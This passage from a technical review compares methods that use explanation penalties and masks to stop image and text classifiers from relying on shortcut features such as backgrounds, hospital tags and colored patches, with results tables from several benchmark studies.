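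A newer method, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026), trains two networks side by side, one to recognize the bird and one to recognize the background. It penalizes similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM heat maps, which pushes the bird network away from the regions that reveal the background. Developers no longer need masks to mark the background's location, but they do have to know that the background is the shortcut and label it in every training image. Training takes about twice as long.

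On Waterbirds, the best version reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, while ordinary training averaged 23.7% and varied widely between runs. Most of that difference probably comes from balanced training batches rather than from the explanation penalty. Medina and colleagues filled the batches evenly from all four combinations of bird and background, which breaks the correlation between bird and background. In preliminary runs, they tested penalties based on eleven measures of similarity between heat maps. Worst-group accuracy on validation images was between 80% and 86% with balancing, and between 16% and 53% when the same penalties were used without it.

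The comparison doesn't include a network trained with balanced batches and no other correction. The closest baseline is GroupDRO, which focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss and uses no explanations. It reached 86.0% with the same balanced batches, so the explanation penalty added about 1.5 points at most.

The best evidence that the penalty itself helps comes from Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures. In its hard version, each breed appears against two backgrounds in training and different ones in the test. With the standard ResNet-50 network, worst-group accuracy was 54.9% after ordinary training, 54.4% with GroupDRO and 66.3% with the best explanation penalty. Balancing did not help GroupDRO here, so the penalty probably accounts for the gain of 11 to 12 points.

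This result is not very secure, though. It averages three runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and three of the five resemblance measures that Medina and colleagues tested in full did slightly or much worse than ordinary training. With ConvNeXt, a newer and larger network, the penalty's lead over GroupDRO shrank to 2.8 points. On an easier version of the same dataset, GroupDRO led 90.3% to 88.1%.

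### Hospitals, views and styles

Some shortcuts are spread over the whole image. Viviano and colleagues combined chest X-rays from a Spanish collection and an American one and trained networks to detect enlarged hearts. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from the Spanish collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the American one. These proportions were reversed in the test data, so a network that used only the source collection to classify images would be right about 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Earlier networks trained on these collections had focused on patients' shoulders, so Viviano and colleagues used the same circular mask for every image, leaving out the edges.

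In a second experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient, either front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from the same direction. Here the masks came from boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

The table gives the average AUC on the shifted test data over ten random seeds. It also gives the overlap between the mask and the heat map, which here is made from input gradients. To compute the overlap, Viviano and colleagues kept as many of the strongest heat-map pixels as the relevant region contains, then divided the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one.

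| Training | AUC, two hospitals | Overlap | AUC, two views | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.93 when hospital and disease were unrelated in training. The best method in the table closed less than a third of the gap between that score and the ordinary network's score when the two were correlated, and the improvements are about as large as the variation between seeds. The gains were much larger in the test with two X-ray views, where the ordinary network scored 0.76 without the correlation. GradMask more than doubled the AUC there, but only to chance level. Its networks followed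 the view less closely but had not learned to recognize pneumonia.

On data without the correlation, the activation-difference penalty lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia, while the gradient penalties made almost no difference.

Viviano and colleagues searched automatically for the best weight for each penalty. For the original gradient penalty, the search chose 10⁻⁴ in both experiments, the smallest value they allowed. The fall in its score from 0.70 to 0.57 may therefore come from other settings, such as a learning rate less than a tenth of the ordinary network's. Still, the search could have chosen a stronger penalty and did not find one that worked better.

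There is a similar reason to doubt that the activation-difference penalty caused the large gain on the two views. When Viviano and colleagues allowed smaller weights, the search chose about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. A term that small can hardly change what a network learns, although they suspect that the penalty is powerful on these images even at tiny weights. The gain more likely came from something else in the procedure, such as the learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than the ordinary network's.

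The results also depend on the validation data. For the results in the table, the validation images had the same reversed correlation as the test images, so the search could select settings that happened to suit the shift. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with validation images that matched the training data and set every penalty weight to 1. On the two views, all the penalized networks scored between 0.33 and 0.37, no better than the ordinary network's 0.37. On the two hospitals, GradMask still scored 0.74 and masked training 0.78, against 0.64 for the ordinary network. The researchers recommend using validation data from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing exactly what differs.

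Viviano and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fact that a mask marks where a network should look but not what it should look for. A network can build a detector from patterns inside the relevant region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. It can also use a shortcut inside the region, which none of these methods forbids. This probably happened with the two views, since the average images of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. Viviano and colleagues also point out that their samples were small, their shifts large and all their real data medical, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

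Medina and colleagues (2026) tested two more shortcuts that share their location with the core feature. In one, the network distinguishes low digits from high ones, and the digits' color indicates the answer in training but misleads in the test. In the other, it classifies whether a celebrity is blond, and most of the blond people in the photographs are women. On hair color, the best explanation penalty and GroupDRO both reached 84.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 39.6% for ordinary training. Medina and colleagues attribute this to hair color and gender being visible in much the same part of the picture, so that their heat maps have to overlap.

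On the colored digits, the explanation penalty beat GroupDRO, 67.6% to 63.8%, even though shape and color occupy exactly the same pixels. But the penalty did almost nothing on its own. Without balanced batches, none of the eleven versions got above 23% accuracy on the worst group in validation.

### Text and questions about pictures

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, trained a language model to judge whether short movie reviews were positive. They added a loss that penalized mismatches between the importance of each word to the model and a mask, made by human annotators, of which words mattered. They tried 18 versions of this loss, combining three explanation methods with six ways of measuring the mismatch, and tested the models on product reviews, restaurant reviews and long movie reviews. They did the same for entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from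 another, testing on a second collection of sentence pairs.

None of the 18 versions did significantly better on data like the training data. On new data the results spread out widely.

| Training | Short movie reviews (familiar) | Restaurant reviews | Long movie reviews | New entailment data (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.2% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 46.2 |
| Gradient times input, absolute error | 94.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 52.4 |
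| Attention weights, absolute error | 93.9% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 50.3 |
| Separately trained explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1% | 83.6% | 74.7% | 40.9 |

The version that performed worst gets its explanations from a component trained to produce them. Joshi and colleagues trained this component to match the human annotations but not to reflect how the classifier worked, and they suggest that this is why the version performed badly. Such a component can learn to highlight the right words while the classifier keeps using others.

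These experiments show that an explanation loss can help a model on new data, but not that it removed a shortcut, because restaurant reviews differ from movie reviews in many ways and nobody had identified the feature that misled the model. Joshi and colleagues used a more direct test, with sets of sentences in which people had made small edits that change the meaning, such as turning a big dog into a small one. They counted how often a model got the original and all its edits right. On movie reviews, the best version of the loss raised this from 73.9% to 81.8%. On entailment, it was 16.8% without the loss and between 12.0% and 19.3% with it. With several versions of the loss, models got noticeably more of the edited sentences right but hardly any more complete sets, so they probably had not learned to follow the changes in meaning much better.

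A general list of emotional words, applied automatically to every movie review, worked about as well as human annotations of each one.

An explanation loss may also help for reasons unrelated to the content of the annotations. Selvaraju and colleagues rewarded attention to the right regions in networks that answer questions about photographs. A later study found that such methods improved accuracy just as much when the annotations were random. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) therefore included a control with random annotations. Its method trains a network to answer correctly when shown only the relevant objects, and to have low confidence when shown only irrelevant ones. It also penalizes the importance of irrelevant objects and rewards agreement with human importance scores.

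The shift was created by grouping questions by their first few words and dividing each group unevenly, with 80% in one set and 20% in the other. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, accuracy on the shifted questions was 36.8% without annotations and 43.8% with the full method. With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the human information mattered here. Hiding random objects during training, which requires no annotation, gave 39.1%. On two datasets of real photographs, the full method gained 2 to 3 points.

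A gradient penalty alone, in the style of GradMask, scored 37.5% on the simple shapes, less than one percentage point above the ordinary network. When Ying and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, penalizing irrelevant objects gave 38.9% and rewarding agreement with human scores gave 41.6%. The reward, a kind that Ross and colleagues had decided against, helped more than the penalty, perhaps because Ying and colleagues' version compares only the pattern of importance and not its size. With a stronger network that already scored 73.8% on the shifted questions, the full method added only about one point.

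### Whether better explanations go with better accuracy

Developers often judge a penalty by whether the heat maps look more sensible afterwards. This would have worked fairly well on the synthetic crosses, because networks with better heat maps also tended to have higher AUC. But masked training produced networks that could count crosses even though their heat maps still highlighted the box.

On the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between heat-map quality and AUC. In the two-hospital data, masked training gave the best AUC but slightly worse heat maps than ordinary training. In the two-view data, the network with the highest AUC had a lower overlap than the ordinary network, while GradMask had the highest overlap but performed at chance. It is unclear what caused the gain from the activation-difference penalty, but whatever the cause, the improvement was not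 visible in those networks' heat maps. Viviano and colleagues concluded that heat maps are a poor way to tell whether a network has learned a shortcut.

When the test data resembles the training data, better heat maps can come with lower accuracy. Rao and colleagues trained networks to name the objects in two large collections of everyday photographs, again with boxes as guidance. With boxes on only 25 images, they raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points and lost 0.3 points of F1, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms. Raising the share further usually lowered F1 more. A few networks improved on both measures, but the general pattern was a trade-off. This makes sense because backgrounds help identify objects in such photographs, as when a street makes a car more likely.

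Ying and colleagues distinguished two properties of an explanation. It is *plausible* if it agrees with what people consider important, and *faithful* if it identifies what the network actually uses. They measured faithfulness by checking whether the network's confidence held when it was given only the highlighted objects and fell when those objects were hidden. Across networks, average plausibility was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). Their best network's explanations were less plausible than the ordinary network's.

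The results were clearer for individual answers. Among the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when its explanation fully agreed with the human one, and about 12.5% of the time when the two disagreed as much as possible. Among the least faithful, accuracy did not vary with agreement. This might account for some of the confusing X-ray results, because a heat map that doesn't reflect the network's reasoning is little use for judging its accuracy. The link between agreement and accuracy is only a correlation, though, and using it requires a human annotation for every new picture.

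They also asked whether any test on familiar data could predict accuracy on shifted data. For 100 networks, they used three reasonable tests of being right for the right reasons, measuring how accurate each network was when given only the relevant objects, how uncertain its output was without them, and how little its output changed when irrelevant objects changed. Ordinary accuracy on familiar data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding these measures did not improve the prediction, nor did adding the plausibility and faithfulness of the explanations.

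Accuracy on familiar data is still not a safe guide in general. In these experiments the shift changed the mix of questions, and networks that were better at answering questions did better on both sets. If the shift reverses a strong shortcut, the ranking of networks can reverse too. When Viviano and colleagues used validation data with the same link between hospital and disease as the training data, masked training had the lowest validation AUC of all the methods, at 0.93, and the highest AUC on the shifted test, at 0.78. Someone choosing by validation AUC would have rejected it and found no reason in its heat maps to reconsider.

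## Dependence on the shortcut between the training points

A penalty on input gradients measures only how the network responds to tiny changes around each training example. The shifts that cause trouble in practice are usually large, such as a different tag in the corner of an X-ray or a different background behind a leaf, so a network can avoid the penalty and still rely on the shortcut.

### Flat at every example

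Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A training example at *x* = 0, where the gradient is 1, would still reveal the dependence on *x*.

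A second flat stretch hides the dependence at both ends, as in the S-shaped response to the opacity *s* of a skin patch. Two ordinary network units can produce a similar curve:

*g*(*s*) = 5 max(0, *s* − 0.4) − 5 max(0, *s* − 0.6)

This function is 0 up to *s* = 0.4, rises with a slope of 5 until it reaches 1 at *s* = 0.6, and then stays at 1. It is therefore flat both without a patch (*s* = 0) and with a full one (*s* = 1).

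The same trick works for shortcuts with more than two values. The gray squares in Decoy MNIST have ten shades in training, one per digit. A staircase function with a flat step at each shade would identify the digit in every training image from its shade and incur no gradient penalty. The networks that Ross and colleagues trained scored 96% on images with random shades, so they evidently did not learn such a staircase.

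Annotating more images of the same kind would not rule these functions out. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, consider a model that satisfies an explanation constraint on *k* randomly drawn examples. They prove that, with probability 1 − *δ*, its average violation on new examples from the same distribution is at most

2*R*ₖ + √( ln(4/*δ*) / 2*k* )

where *R*ₖ measures how easily the violations of models in the chosen class could fit random noise. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.05, while *R*ₖ can be large for a flexible network. But even a perfect guarantee of this kind would only cover the distribution that supplied the examples. The function *g* has a zero gradient on every image from that distribution, and the network still relies on the patch.

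### Smoothing the whole network

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla, Wicker and Weller show the problem with a two-dimensional example. They trained a small network on points whose horizontal position was the core feature and whose vertical position was the shortcut. A classifier that ignores the shortcut has vertical boundaries between the classes. With a penalty on the gradient with respect to vertical position, the boundary was nearly vertical close to the training points but curved elsewhere, so moving a point far enough up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, straightened the boundary.

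Weight decay helps because a smooth function cannot change much between two flat spots. If the slope of *g* changes by at most *M* per unit of opacity and is zero at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, it can reach at most *M*/2 at the midpoint, so *g* can rise by at most *M*/4. But weight decay also smooths the network's response to the core feature, which may need to be sharp.

Heo and colleagues give a more general argument using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its length scales set how far each input has to move before the output changes much. They fit such a function to the training labels and also require its gradient in the shortcut *x*₂ to be zero at every training point. Their Theorem 1 states that moving the shortcut by *δ* then changes the function by

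*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂ + *δ*) − *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≥ (2*δα*/*β*) · Θ(*x*₁²*x*₂⁶ + *δx*₁²*x*₂⁵)

Here *α*/*β* is the average of one over the squared length scale, and Θ leaves out constant factors. The right side shrinks only as *α*/*β* approaches zero, and the gradient constraints don't make it vanish. Lowering *α*/*β* makes the function smoother in every direction, including those of features other than the shortcut. Smoothing only the shortcut's direction would avoid this side effect, but neural networks have no parameter that sets the smoothness of a single feature.

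The theorem is more convincing as an argument about scaling than as a strict lower bound. Reversing the sign of every training label reverses the sign of the left side, so the right side can't be positive for every dataset. A companion result covers two-layer networks whose gradients on the shortcut are exactly zero at the training points. The remaining change in output scales with the size of the shift times the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

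### Training on altered inputs

Developers can also alter the masked region during training and require the network to give the same answer. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes an early version of this method, called CAIPI. A user marks the parts of an explanation that should not matter, and the program adds copies of the example in which those parts differ but the label stays the same. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) extends CAIPI to photographs of people, altering everything outside the person, for example by inverting the colors or reducing the number of shades.

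Heo and colleagues train on the most harmful change they can find. Their loss is

*L* = Σₙ [ ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ) + *γ* max ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ + *m*ₙ*ε*), *y*ₙ) ]

where ℓ is the task loss, *m*ₙ is the mask and *γ* is a weight. The maximum is over all changes *ε* of at most *κ* per pixel, and multiplying by the mask confines them to the irrelevant region. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so they try three approximations.

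*Random noise* replaces the maximum with an average over random changes. *Worst-case search* starts from the original image and takes seven steps, each in the direction that increases the loss most, but it can miss the true maximum. *Interval bounds* pass the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and give a range that contains every possible output. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. These ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks, so Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for networks with fewer than four layers.

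Their Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for training on altered inputs:

|*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂ + *δ*) − *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂)| ≤ 2*C*(*α*/*β*) *δ*ₘₐₓ *f*ₘₐₓ

The factor *δ*ₘₐₓ is the greatest distance along the shortcut between a possible input and its nearest training point, and *f*ₘₐₓ is the function's largest value. *C* is the greatest distance along the shortcut between a possible input and the nearest input with a low loss. If training achieves a low loss everywhere, *C* and the bound are both zero, however sharply the function responds to the core feature.

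Making *C* small requires large changes. Suppose every benign training image has a full patch, no malignant image has one, and training varies the patch's opacity by up to 0.3. The altered benign images then have opacities of at least 0.7 and the altered malignant images at most 0.3, so a network that classifies by *g*(*s*) alone still gets all of them right. The two ranges overlap only if the changes exceed 0.5.

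### When the shortcut covers many pixels

Random noise also has a weakness when the masked region is large. In Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues, a linear model predicts a number *y* from *D* irrelevant features, each an exact copy of *y*, and one core feature, which equals *y* plus noise of variance 1/*K*. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each copy. The fitted model gives each copy a weight of 1/(*D* + *K*) and the core feature a weight of *K*/(*D* + *K*).

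When *K* = 10 and there is one copy, the core feature gets a weight of 10/11, or 0.91. With 1,000 copies, it gets 10/1,010, or about 0.01, and the copies share the remaining 0.99. The model can average the copies, which cancels most of the added noise and leaves a variance of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the core feature. If training added the same random amount to all the copies, averaging would not help, and the core feature would keep its weight of 0.91 for any *D*.

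This example doesn't show that a gradient penalty would do better. In a linear model with squared error, noise of variance 1 has the same effect on average as a squared gradient penalty with a weight of 1, so both give the same answer. Raising the noise variance or the penalty weight can compensate. In deep networks the two methods differ, because training with noise also evaluates the output away from the training point. The worst-case search can change many pixels in combination, but the worst combination becomes harder to find as the number of pixels grows.

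### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues made Decoy MNIST harder because every method they tried did equally well on the original. The shortcut is now a color that fills half of each image and indicates the digit, and the two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the color matches a different digit. The plant and skin image collections are the same as in earlier sections, and the plant test images have average-colored backgrounds.

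The fourth test uses six classes from Salient ImageNet, whose masks separate core from spurious regions in everyday photographs. It measures relative core sensitivity (RCS), which compares accuracy under noise outside the core region with accuracy under noise outside the spurious region. The best possible score is 100, and a score of 0 means that both kinds of noise reduce accuracy equally. The other columns give worst-group accuracy.

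| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin (ISIC) | Salient ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
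| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

On the digits, each method alone left at least one digit with an accuracy of about 50% or less, while the combinations nearly solved the task. On the other datasets, combining the methods helped much less, and on the plants the worst-case search did slightly better alone. The validation images for the digits had the same misleading colors as the test images, so Heo and colleagues could choose settings that suited the test colors.

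To explain the gain on the digits, they measured the typical size of the gradient on the masked half and its ratio to the gradient on the other half. With the gradient penalty, the masked gradient was only 0.0023, but the ratio was 0.26. These figures imply a gradient of roughly 0.009 on the digit, so the penalty had flattened the network's response to nearly everything. With interval bounds, the ratio was much lower, at 0.05, but the masked gradient was 6.7. This network responded mainly to the digit but was still somewhat sensitive to the color, which was spread over half the image.

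When developers combine the two methods, training on altered inputs covers large changes and keeps the network responsive to the digit, while the gradient penalty reduces the remaining small slopes, so the penalty can be mild. In the combination with worst-case search, lowering the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1 hardly changed the result, but at 0.0001 worst-group accuracy fell to 57.2%. The size of the allowed changes also mattered. With a penalty weight of 1, worst-group accuracy was 30.0% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 and 95.8% when it could change by up to 3.

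The Salient ImageNet test shows that over-smoothing reduces accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty, but only to 94.6% with the combination. However, on the skin images the combination took seven times as long to train as an ordinary network. Combining interval bounds with the penalty took 3.5 times as long.

In principle, a penalty on integrated gradients should also detect a function like *g*. Integrated gradients add up the slopes between a baseline and the image, so a full patch would get a score of 1 if the baseline had no patch. On the harder digits, however, a model trained with such a penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6%, possibly because the penalty covers a single path to a single baseline, and rises and falls along that path can cancel out.

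On the skin images, Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patch directly by painting over it with a uniform color close to skin. This lowered accuracy on benign images with patches from 99.0% to 62.2% after training with worst-case search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% after training with interval bounds. Adding the gradient penalty to interval bounds barely changed the drop. These figures vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that the networks still depended on the patch for many of their correct answers. The ordinary part of the loss rewards this dependence because it includes the original images with their patches intact.

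Training on altered inputs also does not make up for the archive's lack of malignant images with patches. Only benign images with patches have masks, so training never alters a malignant image.

At a much larger scale, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, trained networks on more than a million photographs with masks marking the core features. They added random noise outside the core region and penalized the gradient there. Accuracy on images with this noise rose by 12 points, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so part of the gain may be tolerance for noise rather than less reliance on the background.

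### Penalizing the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighborhood of each training example. Their method, called R4 for "robustly right for the right reasons", uses the loss

*L* = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ max ‖*m* · ∇*f*(*x* + *mξ*)‖

where the maximum is over changes *ξ* to the masked region of size less than *ε*. For the function *g*, a neighborhood of 0.3 around *s* = 0 or *s* = 1 is still completely flat, so the penalty remains zero. With a neighborhood of 0.5, it includes the slope of 5.

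If the masked gradient is at most *δ*\* throughout the neighborhood, a masked change of size *ε* can alter the output by at most *δ*\**ε*. The paper gives a looser bound, *δ*\**ε*(1 + *ε*/2). A small penalty therefore limits how much changing the shortcut can alter the output. A small gradient at a single point does not guarantee this. The limit applies only within the neighborhood, and only if training finds the true maximum.

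Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum in the same three ways: random samples, a worst-case search and interval bounds. Their formulas for these versions measure how much the gradient changes within the neighborhood, not its size. They would not penalize a constant gradient, even if it were large, so the penalty also has to include the gradient at the training example itself.

The table compares worst-group accuracies, except for Salient ImageNet, where it again uses RCS. The digit images here have the shortcut in a corner, as in the original Decoy MNIST, so their scores are not comparable with those above. In the movie reviews, every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while the test reviews contain one of these words at random.

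| Training | Digits | Movie reviews | Plants | Skin (ISIC) | Salient ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 51.6 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty (Heo and colleagues) | 88.1% | – | 76.0% | 70.9% | – |
| R4, random samples | 88.9% | 74.0% | 66.5% | 78.2% | 62.4 |
| R4, worst-case search | 89.5% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 66.7% | 68.5 |
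| R4, interval bounds | 94.7% | – | 82.3% | 71.5% | – |

On every dataset, at least one version of R4 beat the earlier methods, but no single version was best on all of them. Some averages are unstable. For example, the score for random samples on the plant dataset has a standard deviation of 29 points.

Ghitu and colleagues found more evidence of over-smoothing. They computed how much the gradient could vary under small changes to the input. On the skin images, the original gradient penalty reduced this range from 0.42 to 0.002 for the masked pixels and from 0.45 to 0.002 for the rest. The network had become insensitive to both the patch and the lesion, and average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%.

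They also varied the weight decay and the share of training images with masks. On the digits, the accuracy of the gradient penalty and three other methods depended strongly on weight decay but not on how many images had masks. Some of the improvement that earlier work credited to explanation penalties may therefore have come from general smoothing. R4 with interval bounds was the exception, since it worked without weight decay but failed without masks.

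Adding or removing layers sharply reduced that version's worst-group accuracy, even though the possible variation in the masked gradients stayed close to zero. So even a guarantee that the gradient on the shortcut is stable is weak evidence that the network has learned the core feature.

### Training on the object alone

Removing a masked region is the largest possible change to it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared removal with explanation penalties on images of clothes pasted onto small photographs. The shortcut was a colored square in one corner, the type of background or a color cast over the whole image, and it matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training cases. They took the training terms from VISFIS, Ying and colleagues' method, and tested each one separately.

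Training on copies that showed only the clothes raised average accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points. Penalizing gradients outside the clothes, or rewarding gradients that matched their outline, raised it by at most 1.6 points. Yet the two gradient terms improved the heat maps most, raising the share of importance that fell on the clothes by up to 14 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each term's weight by accuracy on the shifted test images, so all these gains are probably overstated.

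The networks were also tested on images that contained only the clothes or only the shortcut. Training on the clothes alone most consistently shifted reliance toward the clothes, especially when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well against the color cast, because isolating the clothes does not remove the color from them.

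## Dependence that one explanation method hides and another shows

An explanation penalty lowers the importance that one explanation method assigns to a shortcut. Some other methods may still highlight the shortcut after training because they measure importance differently. If they do, either the network still relies on the shortcut in a way the penalized method doesn't detect, or the other methods are wrong.

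### Wrong-reason scores on Decoy MNIST

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, studied this on Decoy MNIST, the handwritten digits with a gray square whose shade gives away the answer in training. They trained small convolutional networks with penalties on different explanations, then examined each network with four explanation methods. For each method they computed a *wrong-reason score*:

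WR = Σⱼ *M*ⱼ · [*E*ⱼ > *α*] / Σⱼ *M*ⱼ

The mask *M*ⱼ is 1 if pixel *j* belongs to the gray square and 0 otherwise. *E*ⱼ is the pixel's importance, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 1 if the importance exceeds the threshold *α*, and 0 if not. The score is therefore the share of the square's pixels that the method marks as important. In the earlier comparison that introduced the score, Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting *α* to the average importance of all pixels in the test set.

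The columns of the table show which explanation the penalty acted on, and all but the last row give wrong-reason scores.

| Explanation method | No penalty | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Influence functions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
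| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.7% | 27.9% |
| *Test accuracy* | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 98.3% |

Penalizing input gradients reduced the scores for both input gradients and the closely related integrated gradients to zero. Test accuracy rose to 98.8%, the same as for networks trained without gray squares. But Grad-CAM still marked 13.3% of the square as important, and LIME marked 32.1%.

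Penalizing several explanations together gave cleaner maps. With penalties on both input gradients and Grad-CAM, the Grad-CAM score fell to 3.1%, but the LIME score was still 29.6%. Adding the penalty on influence functions changed little. None of the combinations was clearly more accurate than the best single penalty, but accuracy on this dataset was already close to its maximum.

### Weak reliance or a false alarm

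Test accuracy limits how much the networks can still rely on the shade, because the shades are random in the test images. The networks trained with a gradient penalty made no more mistakes than networks trained on images without squares. They might still rely on the shade weakly, so that it shifts the probabilities without changing many answers. That could matter on harder images, where a small shift can change the answer.

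LIME's remaining scores could also be a false alarm. The wrong-reason score measures only whether a pixel's importance is above average, not how strongly the pixel affects the output. If a heat map were pure noise, with values drawn from a bell curve around zero, about 34% of its pixels would be above average after the negative values were set to zero. The gray square would then score about 34% even though the map contained no information about it. LIME's remaining scores are close to this level, though the comparison is rough because LIME usually scores whole image regions instead of single pixels.

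Grad-CAM has a different problem. If the networks used the usual 2-by-2 pooling, each cell in their last convolutional layer receives information from a patch 14 pixels wide, half the width of the image. The patch for a corner cell contains the gray square and often part of the digit, so Grad-CAM can highlight the corner because of the digit.

Computing the same scores for networks that never had a shortcut to learn would help show whether the remaining score reflects reliance on the square. If Grad-CAM marks 13% of the square in those networks too, the score is not a sign of reliance. Ideally, these networks would be trained on images containing squares of random shades, since an unfamiliar square might disturb the output. Another control would be to change only the square's shade in each test image and record how much the probabilities change. Friedrich and colleagues report neither control.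 They give the accuracy of networks trained without squares, but not those networks' wrong-reason scores.

The closest available control is a network trained without any explanation penalty, on the original images plus copies in which the square's pixels were randomized. It reached 98.9% accuracy, with wrong-reason scores of 14.7% for Grad-CAM and 36.9% for LIME, slightly higher than after the gradient penalty. Since two very different ways of discouraging the shortcut left similar scores, it is more likely that those scores are a false alarm. The network isn't a clean control, though, because the square's shade still predicted the digit in the original half of its training data.

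The skin-lesion results give more reason to worry about remaining reliance. In the earlier comparison, Friedrich and colleagues tested networks on malignant images together with benign images that either all had a colored patch or all lacked one. Penalizing Grad-CAM explanations cut their wrong-reason score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 93.0% to 92.3% with patches and staying at 88.4% without them. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy with patches as a sign that the networks still used them to some extent. Patched images may be easier for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure reliance directly.

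Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the mask marks. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty on contextual decomposition raised test accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 points with masks that marked an arbitrary rectangle away from the squares. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the method fails a basic sanity check.

### Networks with known reliance

Researchers can test explanation methods on networks already known to rely on a particular feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a way to build such networks for two-class tasks. The procedure keeps each original label with probability *r* and flips it otherwise, then adds a feature to the input that reveals the new label. A classifier that ignores this feature has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. When *r* = 0.5, this limit is 50%,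 so a network that scores 95% on a large test set must be using the added feature.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether trained networks relied on three possible shortcuts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added a shortcut to images that a network had not assigned to a certain class, then counted how often the network switched to that class. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and all three shortcuts.

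They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the resulting heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity for input gradients (1 means identical).

| Images | Networks that rely on the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

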